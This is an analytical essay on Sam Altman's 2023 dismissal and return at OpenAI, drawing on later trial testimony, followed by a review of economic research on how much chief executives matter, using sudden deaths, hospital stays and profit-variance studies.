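The directors told Altman of his dismissal by video call at about noon in California on Friday, November 17. He testified that they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. When he heard that they planned to announce the dismissal in a blog post, he warned them that it would throw the company into chaos. They told him it was too late to stop it.

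Brockman learned in a separate eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat and that Altman had lost his job. He testified that nobody told him why he had been removed from the board, according to Lopatto (2026). The directors had meant to keep him as an employee, but he resigned within hours, and so did Pachocki and two other researchers. Brockman expected to start a new AI company with Altman.

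The public announcement, as quoted by The Verge (2026), said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The announcement named no incident. Sutskever testified that the board had chosen the phrase carefully. He defended the dismissal at a staff meeting on the day of the announcement, and later said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

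By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return. Press reports said the directors had agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. The directors were also considering a merger with Anthropic, which could have put Amodei in charge of both companies.

Sutskever and Toner remember the merger talks differently. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles that soon ended the discussion. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He remembered being very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly called this false, saying that she had not arranged the call and that she disagreed that the others had supported a merger. In her trial testimony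 she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Her willingness to consider it may have looked like support to Sutskever, who strongly opposed it.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine that being true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

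Toner's answer makes more sense for a nonprofit than for an ordinary company. Directors acting for shareholders would count the collapse of the business as a loss. OpenAI's directors were responsible for a mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and they could in principle decide that a company under the wrong leader was worse for that mission than no company. In the test set out earlier, they would then value *L*, the loss if others follow a leader out, at much less than the financial loss. Employees and investors had no reason to value it the same way.

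Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday the 19th to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. D'Angelo tried to find an arrangement that the rest of the board would accept. Field reports that Altman and Murati, the interim chief executive appointed to replace him, exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours. In one, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal did not work. In another, he asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes. She had done so while the board was still deciding whether to let him run the company.

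The directors then issued a statement saying that they stood by their decision and that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella she was not signing it. Late that night Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "very bad". He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors wanted someone other than her in place as the new chief executive that night, and she described their choice as "rando twitch guy".

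The board's second successor to Altman was Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming service Twitch. Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but other accounts date Shear's appointment to Sunday, so the time is probably Eastern. OpenAI had had three chief executives in three days. Shear promised to investigate the dismissal and, like the first successor, did not start by defending it.

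On Monday the 20th, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, if the directors refused. One count is 745 of 770 employees, or about 97%. Field gives more than 750, perhaps only because the signatures were counted at a different time. The employees, with Murati the first to sign, also accused the directors of replacing her against the company's interests.

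Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. He said at the trial that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). His shares were also at risk. Heath reports that Sutskever's vested stake was worth $4 billion at the time, but Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing it.

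Sutskever's change of mind was not enough to reverse the dismissal, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the four remaining directors. OpenAI had no owners who could replace them, so Altman could return only if they agreed.

### The terms of return

The two sides reached agreement on Tuesday the 21st, and Altman was chief executive again the next day. The deal gave the board a new majority, but Altman did not immediately regain his board seat.

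| Director before the dismissal | Part in the dismissal | Position after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed | Chief executive, without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | Removed from the board, then resigned | Returned to the company, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Signed, then changed sides | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Signed | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Signed | Left the board |
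| Tasha McCauley | Signed | Left the board |

Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him and D'Angelo on the three-member board. Although Altman had insisted that every director who supported his removal should go, he accepted that D'Angelo would stay. He also accepted an investigation into his conduct.

McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. Altman had proposed him for the board earlier in 2023, and she thought she remembered Taylor saying he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Musk's lawyers suggested that Microsoft had influenced the choice of directors. Nadella answered that Microsoft had put forward 14 names only as suggestions, and none of them joined at first, according to Lopatto (2026). One, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined later.

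### The review and the verdict

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board, and Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors.

OpenAI published no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman later recalled that the new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis testified that her main concern was that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. The investigators interviewed Sutskever, but he said he was too removed from the process to judge it.

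The board did not need cause to dismiss Altman, and his behaviour might have justified dismissal without requiring it, so the published conclusion does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss him. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell which of the directors' complaints the lawyers confirmed, or whether the lawyers thought Altman had misled anyone intentionally.

Murati testified that after Altman was reinstated, he continued the behavior she had complained about, delaying controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to found another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, and Murati left later that year.

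Musk's lawsuit could have forced Altman out a second time, because Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from OpenAI's leadership. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued the time limit for the claims, two to three years, had expired. On 18 May 2026 the jury agreed that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023 or whether they had been right to dismiss him.

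## Why the OpenAI dismissal was reversed

On Sunday 19 November 2023, OpenAI's directors refused to reinstate Sam Altman, and on Tuesday they agreed to. An explanation has to account for both the size of the staff revolt and why the directors reversed their decision when they did. Ilya Sutskever's change of sides is not enough to explain the reversal, because he had only one of the four votes.

### Microsoft's offer

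Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed Microsoft's response from court exhibits. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Satya Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. On Sunday night, after the directors chose Shear, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

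Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft expected to spend roughly $25 billion on taking in the staff, mostly to replace their stakes in OpenAI. Another report's figure of up to $29 billion is compatible with this. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, quotes The Information's account of a message from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who put the cost at $25 billion without Sutskever's stake and $29 billion with the part he already owned outright. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the actual stakes must have varied enormously. Microsoft had reason to pay so much, because a memo to its board that January had projected a return of $92 billion on its investment.

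Microsoft was also an unusually good place for the staff to go. It had the computing power they needed and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of the same work with the same colleagues.

The revolt began before Microsoft's offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Greg Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. GeekWire dates this to Friday night. The directors were discussing Altman's return on Saturday, before Nadella had announced anything. But those talks failed, and the offer became public after the directors had refused to reinstate Altman and before they agreed to do so.

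Helen Toner, one of the directors who gave in, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The timing supports her account, although she may prefer an explanation in which a giant company forced her to give in.

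Nadella testified that employees were about to quit en masse and that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He did not describe the offer to hire them as a demand for Altman's reinstatement. In his deposition he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", though better than losing them to competitors. His account and Toner's can both be true, because Altman was the one demanding reinstatement, and Microsoft's offer strengthened his position whether or not Nadella intended it to.

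Microsoft tried to influence the terms of Altman's return. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella opposed two candidates for the new board, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was formally free to do so, but the directors were negotiating with people Nadella had just offered jobs.

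### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of future profits, and would soon have a chance to sell some. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team*, written during the crisis, put OpenAI's valuation in the sale at more than $80 billion (the figure usually quoted is $86 billion). The article estimated that each key employee's units would have been worth more than $10 million, and assumed that the dismissal had made them worthless.

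Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. The sale could go ahead if the board gave in, and if it refused, they could move to Microsoft, where they might hope for compensation. Employees who stayed at OpenAI while everyone else left would have faced the greatest financial risk.

But money does not easily explain why employees offered to resign on Friday night. They had no promise from Microsoft then and were putting their units at risk, which suggests real loyalty to Altman or Brockman. However, offering to resign is easier than resigning, and only a handful of people left that day. Microsoft's public promise to match everyone's pay apparently came on Tuesday, after most of the staff had signed the letter.

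Employees could also see what their colleagues were doing. Hundreds joined an online campaign by posting hearts to support Altman's return, Field reports, and many repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Anyone who stayed silent risked standing out. As in Granovetter's threshold model, each public message made it easier for the next person to join.

Some employees may have signed the letter supporting Altman because they feared retaliation if he came back and their names were missing. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Mira Murati after she had criticised him. This allegation makes fear a possible motive, but it concerns only one senior executive and is poor evidence that fear moved more than 700 people to sign.

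The letter was also part of the negotiations. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Altman evidently knew about the letter before the directors received it, so the revolt was less spontaneous than it looked from outside, although the signatures could still be sincere.

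Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 interview, Altman attributed the staff's support to having brought together people motivated by the same mission, rather than to himself in particular. This explanation flatters the company, but it is probably partly accurate. Someone can believe in OpenAI's mission, be fond of Altman and want to keep $10 million, and we cannot tell from a signature which mattered most.

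### The successor who wanted the decision undone

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive the next day. Toner testified that Murati did not want the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner believed Murati did not realize that she was the person best placed to do this, because her own complaints had helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said she was waiting to see how events would turn out and had shown no interest in telling her team about her conversations with the directors.

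Murati explained that she feared for the company. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Reuters reporting quoted in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Her messages from the time fit this. On Sunday night she told Altman she hoped "Satya can help undo this". On Monday morning she asked Satya Nadella to publicly support the team so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk).

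By then she was also working to reverse the dismissal. Early on Monday she told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and she called the employees' letter "our petition".

Murati could believe both that Altman managed badly and that dismissing him this way was worse. In her written complaints she had asked him to lead more clearly, but she had not asked the board to fire him. The directors seem to have assumed from her evidence that she would support the dismissal. Allegro's directors, by contrast, had waited until their chosen successor agreed to take over.

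Toner reasonably criticizes Murati for withholding information the staff needed. Employees might have taken the accusations more seriously if they had known that a respected executive had supplied much of the evidence. But the directors chose Murati, gave her less than a day to prepare, and went ahead without her commitment to defend them.

Murati's support for the board might not have prevented the revolt, since employees were offering to resign within hours of the announcement, but it would probably have made the revolt smaller. Instead, hesitant employees saw that Murati, whom the board had picked to replace Altman, was the first to sign the letter.

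### Silence about the reasons

Microsoft learned of the dismissal from Murati, who called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said he could not get clear answers from the board afterwards and suspected "jealousies". The directors had some reason not to warn Nadella earlier, because he might have told Altman. That reason no longer applied once they had told Altman, and they had about a day to persuade Nadella before his lawyers finished preparing the subsidiary.

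On Sunday night Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, but they never gave the staff a comparable account. They may have been protecting their sources, since a detailed explanation would have exposed Murati and Sutskever, or they may have feared a lawsuit. Employees therefore had to choose between supporting a chief executive they knew and believing an accusation the board had not backed with examples.

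The directors were under pressure too. Toner said soon afterwards that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

Sutskever's change of sides on Monday hurt the board beyond the loss of his vote. He was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who worked at OpenAI, and once he signed the employees' letter, they could point out that even Altman's chief accuser wanted him back. But he said he signed to save the company, so the threatened walkout was partly why he changed his mind, and his switch was not a separate cause of the reversal.

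### Could the company's collapse serve the mission?

Toner had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Murati thought the directors meant it, and told Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work).

The difficulty with Toner's position is that if the company collapsed, its researchers could use their knowledge to build the same technology elsewhere, possibly for employers with no nonprofit board. This was a general worry on Saturday, but by Monday there was a specific plan for Altman to lead nearly the whole staff inside Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors would have no authority over them.

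Some invented numbers show why this mattered. Suppose the directors judge the outcomes by their value to the mission:

| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| OpenAI continues under a new chief executive | 10 |
| OpenAI collapses and its staff scatter | 5 |
| Altman returns under a new board | 4 |
| Altman and the staff move to Microsoft | 1 |

Before the offer, the directors can ignore the threat to quit. If they refuse to reinstate Altman, they end up with 10 or 5, and both are better than 4. After the offer, a walkout leads to 1 instead of 5. If *q* is the chance that the staff go, refusing is worth

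10 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 10 − 9*q*

This is better than 4 only if *q* is below two-thirds. The directors had little reason to expect that, since about 97% of employees were threatening to leave.

A board can hold out against a threat only if it can accept the consequences of the threat being carried out. Toner and her colleagues may well have been ready to accept the company's collapse, but Microsoft replaced that outcome with one they considered worse. The proposed merger with Anthropic was their one other way to keep the organisation out of Altman's hands, but Microsoft might have been able to block it because its 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over mergers.

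Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that Toner, when asked in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, answered "of course" and said the directors had known the decision would be painful. They could have known that without knowing who would hire the staff.

### Altman or the staff?

The staff's threat to leave was almost certainly necessary for the reversal. Without it, Microsoft could have hired Altman, Brockman and a few researchers, and the directors would have kept the company and its new chief executive. In 2017, Uber's board rejected a petition for Travis Kalanick's return. Only about 8% of employees had signed it, and they did not threaten to leave.

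It is harder to say whether Microsoft's offer was necessary for the reversal. The board had considered reinstating Altman before Microsoft made the offer, and other companies wanted to hire OpenAI's staff. Siegler notes that the leaders of Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman. But competing offers would have split the employees, and a new company would have needed money and computers. The directors might have bet that many employees would lose interest in leaving after a few weeks. Microsoft's offer made that bet much riskier, and Toner's testimony suggests that the offer was decisive for at least one director.

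The share sale, Murati's opposition and the board's silence help explain why so many people signed the letter. Nobody can tell how many would have signed if the directors had explained themselves or chosen a successor who agreed with them. All three factors predated Sunday night, so they do not explain why the directors changed their minds on Tuesday.

The directors could not do without the staff. Nadella told the jury he had wanted to "hang on to the band". The $25 billion was the price of the employees' stakes, and Altman held no stake. He mattered that weekend largely because the employees were willing to follow him. If they had been willing to work for Shear, OpenAI would have lost an exceptional fundraiser but kept its researchers, models and customers.

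The revolt is therefore little evidence of whether Altman was indispensable in the strict sense, because it shows only what would have happened under a successor the staff rejected, who was not necessarily the best available. Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024, and OpenAI's revenue still grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Altman was gone for five days, which was too short to test how the company would do without him.

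### Who can dismiss Altman now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

The Foundation has more power than its shareholding suggests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of OpenAI's original restructuring plan, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. Those others are presumably the shareholders, since Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors. If so, investors have gained a power they lacked in 2023, though the Foundation would still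 choose the replacements.

The Foundation can also stop a model's release. The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

Formally, OpenAI Group's board can now dismiss Altman, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace that board with directors who will. But nearly the same people would make both decisions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and described their members as largely deferring to Altman. In May 2026 the only difference was that the Foundation's board also included Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee and cannot sit on the company's board under the agreement with California.

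Both boards have since grown. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined them in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers the directors had considered in 2023. He votes on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's.

If nobody has left since, the Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Under simple majority rule, replacing the company's directors would take six votes, at least four of them from those directors themselves. Dismissing Altman directly would take five of the company's nine directors if all of them voted. Altman sits on both boards. Field and Lopatto reported that when Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he would ever fire himself, he answered that he had "no current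 plans to do so".

A secret dismissal would be harder to arrange than in 2023, because more people would have to agree. The staff could still threaten to leave, and they have more money at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026, roughly ten times the valuation for the 2023 share sale, and the company may list on the stock market in 2027. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft now that it buys computing power from several suppliers, but any rival with enough money and computers could make OpenAI's employees an offer like Nadella's.

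## How much a chief executive matters: evidence from deaths, illness and replacement

In most of these disputes, including those at TCW and OpenAI, someone said that the leader could not be replaced. Such claims are hard to check because nobody can run the same company twice, once under each leader. Economists therefore look for events that remove a chief executive but are unrelated to the company's performance, such as a sudden death or a stay in hospital.

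Comparing a company's results before and after a dismissal is simpler, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that every company earns 8% on its assets in an average year, whoever runs it, and that luck adds or subtracts 4 points with equal probability. Boards dismiss chief executives only after bad years, when profits are 4%. The following year's profits will be 12% or 4%, so on average they will be

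(12 + 4) ÷ 2 = 8%

Profits rise by 4 points after the average dismissal, although the new chief executives are no better than the old ones. Companies that kept their chief executives after an equally bad year would see the same recovery. Boards also tend to make other changes when they replace a leader, such as closing factories or selling divisions, and these affect profits.

### Share prices after a sudden death

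When a chief executive dies in a car accident or of an unexpected heart attack, the board has made no decision and investors have had no warning. Researchers measure the abnormal return, which is the change in the company's share price around the news minus the change expected from the movement of the whole market.

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) found that the deaths of 53 senior executives had little average effect on share prices, but that price changes varied unusually widely. Larger samples gave similar averages. *What death can tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014) covered 149 sudden deaths between 1991 and 2008, 81 of them of chief executives. Share prices fell by an average of 1.22% over three trading days, too little to rule out chance. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland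 and Campbell, 2017) found an average fall of only 0.3% after 240 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2009.

An average near zero could mean that chief executives hardly matter, or that large gains at some companies cancel large losses at others. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They examined 152 sudden deaths at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. In the four trading days around the news, a tenth of the share prices fell by at least 13% and another tenth rose by at least 11%. In an ordinary four-day period shortly before, the figures were 6.1% and 6.4%. About half of the movement at these extremes was therefore normal, and the deaths probably account for the rest.

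Nguyen and Nielsen, like Quigley and colleagues, found that share prices rose after 42% of the deaths. Nguyen and Nielsen infer that the executives in these cases were paid more than they contributed. But about half of all share prices beat the market over any few days, so many of the rises may have had nothing to do with the person who died. The unusually wide spread of price changes after the deaths is better evidence that some companies gained.

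Investors' first reactions to a chief executive's death predicted how the company later fared. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies that had not lost a chief executive, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Profitability also tended to fall in the first group and rise in the second. An earlier study of 109 deaths had found no unusual change in average profits. Jenter and colleagues confirm that result but attribute it to rises at some companies offsetting falls at others.

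### Turning a price change into money

Take a company worth $1.5 billion, the average in Nguyen and Nielsen's sample. Suppose that its chief executive dies suddenly and the shares fall 5% while the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is −6%, which comes to

−6% × $1,500 million = −$90 million

Investors know that the board will appoint someone else, so the $90 million is the difference between the company's value under the old leader and its expected value under the successor, including the cost of the transition. It does not measure everything the chief executive did for the company. If the company would be worth only $900 million with nobody in charge, having a chief executive at all is worth $600 million, but having this one instead of the expected successor is worth at most $90 million.

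That is close to the definition of indispensability used here, except that investors price in the successor they expect, who may be worse than the best available. Part of a large fall in the share price may therefore reflect investors' doubt that the board will choose well.

The change in share price also excludes any value the chief executive was taking as pay. Nguyen and Nielsen found that share prices fell further after the deaths of unusually well-paid executives. From this they estimated that chief executives keep about 65 cents of each extra dollar they produce, so shareholders lose only the remaining 35 cents when they die.

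Even then, the $90 million could be mostly chance. In an ordinary four-day period, a tenth of the companies that Jenter and colleagues studied lost at least 6.1% of their value. Researchers can average out such movements over 150 deaths, but not for a single company.

### Why a share price can rise on a death

If boards always employed the best available chief executive for reasonable pay, that person's death could never make shareholders better off. When the share price rises after a chief executive dies, and the rise is not due to chance, investors believe that the board should have replaced that person or was paying them too much.

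Lower pay for successors does not seem to explain the large rises in share prices. Jenter and colleagues found usable pay figures for 48 of the deaths, and the median successor earned 7% more than the chief executive who had died. The average change in annual pay was only 0.05% of the company's market value. Investors seem to have expected the successor to do a better job.

The average price change depended heavily on who had died and on the size of the company:

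| Chief executive or company | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founder, youngest third | −5.9% |
| Founder, oldest third | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | almost −7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% (could be chance) |

Age alone does not explain the gains. After adjusting for company size and other traits, the researchers found that shares rose 3.7% when the chief executive was over 62 and had served more than 14 years, but fell 0.5% when one of that age had served less time. This is consistent with long service protecting chief executives from dismissal. A board can still remove an older chief executive it appointed recently, so one who remains in office is probably doing well.

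The median company took 15 days to name a permanent successor, and neither the delay nor the choice of an outsider significantly predicted the change in share price. The companies hurt most by a death may have hurried to name someone, so this doesn't show that preparation is useless.

These results are weak evidence of how much a large company would lose by dismissing its chief executive. Half of the companies in the full sample, which also includes deaths after an illness, had less than $92 million in assets. Unlike a dismissed chief executive, one who has died cannot start a rival firm, recruit former colleagues or campaign to return. In the test set out earlier, deaths therefore provide some evidence about *S* − *I*, the difference between the successor and the incumbent, but almost none about *pL*, the expected loss from people following a leader out.

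### Days in hospital

Hospital stays take chief executives away from work temporarily, which makes it possible to compare a company's results with and without the same person in charge. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell.

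People who have been in hospital are away from work for much longer than the stay itself, which helps explain how ten days in hospital could have such an effect. Employees with no hospital stay missed an average of seven days a year, while those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39.

Poor company performance might also cause illness through stress, or a chief executive might postpone treatment until business was slow. The researchers therefore repeated the test with illnesses unrelated to stress, and with the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The findings held in both cases. They also held among companies that kept the same chief executive afterwards, so changes of leader do not explain them.

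The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. The loss was greater at companies with younger chief executives, at fast-growing companies and at family firms.

The study compares a working chief executive with an absent one, not with a permanent successor. Colleagues may postpone important decisions until the chief executive returns, which they would not do under a new one. The results are therefore good evidence that someone has to do the job, but much weaker evidence on whether it has to be the same person. They also come mostly from small and medium-sized businesses, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches.

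### Skill, luck and company profits

Researchers also estimate how much of the variation in profits across many companies and years is associated with each possible cause. They first account for the year, then the industry, then the company, and attribute to the chief executive any remaining variation that coincides with changes in who holds the job. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15% of the total variation.

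Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that much of the measured CEO effect was luck. If each chief executive rolled a die four times, some would average 5 and others 2, and the method would record a difference between them although none had any skill. Companies' average profits under each chief executive vary by chance in the same way, because chief executives serve for only a few years. Fitza replaced the real profits of about 1,400 American companies with random numbers. The CEO effect should have disappeared, but it only fell from 17.7% to 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in profits could be attributed to chief executives and clearly distinguished from chance.

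Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis with nearly the same data and got similar raw figures. They argued that Fitza should have used the standard correction for the number of chief executives in the calculation, because adding more executives makes any set of numbers seem better explained. They also used a multilevel model, which allows for an average over a few years being partly luck.

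| Method | CEO effect with real profits | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original calculation | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's repetition | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with the correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Their criticism of the method is convincing, because a sound method should find no effect in random numbers. But Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect almost disappears under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method one uses. The random numbers in his first study were independent of one another, whereas the effects of real luck can last for years. A patent won under one chief executive may raise profits for most of the next one's tenure, and one cannot distinguish this from skill using profit figures alone.

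The size of the disagreement becomes clearer in terms of profits. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, the variance attributed to chief executives is 13.72, and its square root gives the standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference from the average:

√13.72 = 3.7 percentage points of return on assets

That would be a very large difference, since the average company in their data earned less than 5%. Taylor's model of dismissals starts from a smaller spread, 2.4 points. If Fitza is right about lasting luck, the true figure could be much lower than either.

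Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to separate the effect of managers from that of their companies by following executives who moved between firms. If two companies each have unusually high profits under the same manager and normal profits under others, that manager is a plausible cause. According to Nguyen and Nielsen, Bertrand and Schoar found large differences between managers, with a standard deviation of 7 points of annual profitability. But Jenter and colleagues report that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) could not replicate the result in a larger sample.

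Moves between companies are not random either. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, who will then seem to have caused the cuts. The method also leaves out everyone who has worked at only one company, including many founders.

### Founders

Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 1% on average after the death of a listed company's chief executive, whether or not the executive was a founder. Among founders, there was a 13-point gap between young and old, which they think may reflect founders' greater control. A founder who is hard to overrule can do more good or more harm than a hired manager. According to Nguyen and Nielsen, prices in Johnson and colleagues' 1985 sample rose 3.5% after the deaths of founders and fell about 1% after the deaths of others. But all these studies include few founders, and the results for particular kinds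 of founder are based on very small groups.

The losses are much clearer in young companies. Jenter and colleagues cite studies of Norway by Becker and Hvide (2022) and of the United States by Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), which found that an entrepreneur's death severely reduced a start-up's survival, growth and profitability. The founder of a small firm may be its main salesperson and the only one who fully understands the product, and may have no deputy.

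Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied start-ups whose investors had replaced a founder. In a simple comparison, these companies did worse than others, presumably because investors replace founders when a company is in trouble. Ewens and Marx then used changes in state laws on non-compete clauses, which affect how many outside executives are free to take a job. These changes alter the chance of replacement for reasons unrelated to how well a particular start-up is doing. With this method, they found that replacing the founder improved performance. The estimate assumes that the laws had little effect on start-ups in other ways, such as by making it harder to hire engineers.

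The findings on deaths and replacements are compatible. A death removes good and bad founders alike, without warning, and often leaves nobody to take over, whereas investors choose which founders to replace and can look for a successor first. A founder's sudden death may therefore do serious harm to a company that would have benefited from a planned replacement.

### What a board can know about its own chief executive

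Traits that a board can easily look up, such as age, length of service and company size, together explained less than 35% of the variation in share-price changes after a chief executive's death. The changes varied about as much among old, long-serving chief executives as among others, so a board can infer little about a particular executive from the average gain after such deaths.

Steve Jobs's departure from Apple in 1985 shows how misleading the averages can be. He was a young founder at a company that had been listed for less than five years, and deaths of young founders and of chief executives at newly listed companies are among the most costly to shareholders. Yet Apple's shares rose when he left, by which time he had no operating role. He later returned as chief executive and transformed the company. His value depended on which job he held, when he held it and who the alternative was,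 and the averages capture none of these.

Directors have better information to go on than a chief executive's age and tenure. They can find out which decisions the chief executive made personally, which clients would talk to a deputy, and how divisions perform when left alone. Large shareholders may also have useful information, since their reactions predicted later results well, but asking them about a possible dismissal risks a leak.

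A leader's temporary absence can also show a board how much the company depends on that person. Market Basket's directors had 15 weeks of trading without Arthur T. Demoulas before they dismissed him. But an absence exaggerates the harm of losing the leader if a stand-in postpones decisions that a permanent successor would make, and understates it if the leader's main contribution is choosing products or a strategy that take years to affect profits.

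Beliefs about chief executives have also changed over time. Quigley and colleagues found that the average share price movement, up or down, after a chief executive's sudden death grew from 3.0% in 1950–69 to 5.2% in 1970–89 and 7.9% in 1990–2009. For a company worth $1.3 billion, they put the increase over the whole period at about $65 million. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, argue that chief executives came to seem more important because they had become more important. Their evidence is that a rising share of the variation in profits is attributed to chief executives, so it is open to Fitza's objection about luck.

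Fame is a particularly poor guide to how much a chief executive matters. Nearly 60% of BusinessWeek covers featured a single chief executive in the early 1950s, a higher share than in the late 1990s, although share prices reacted much less to chief executives' deaths in the earlier period. Earlier research cited by Quigley and colleagues also found that the press focuses more on leaders when companies or the economy are doing well, whatever the leaders have contributed.

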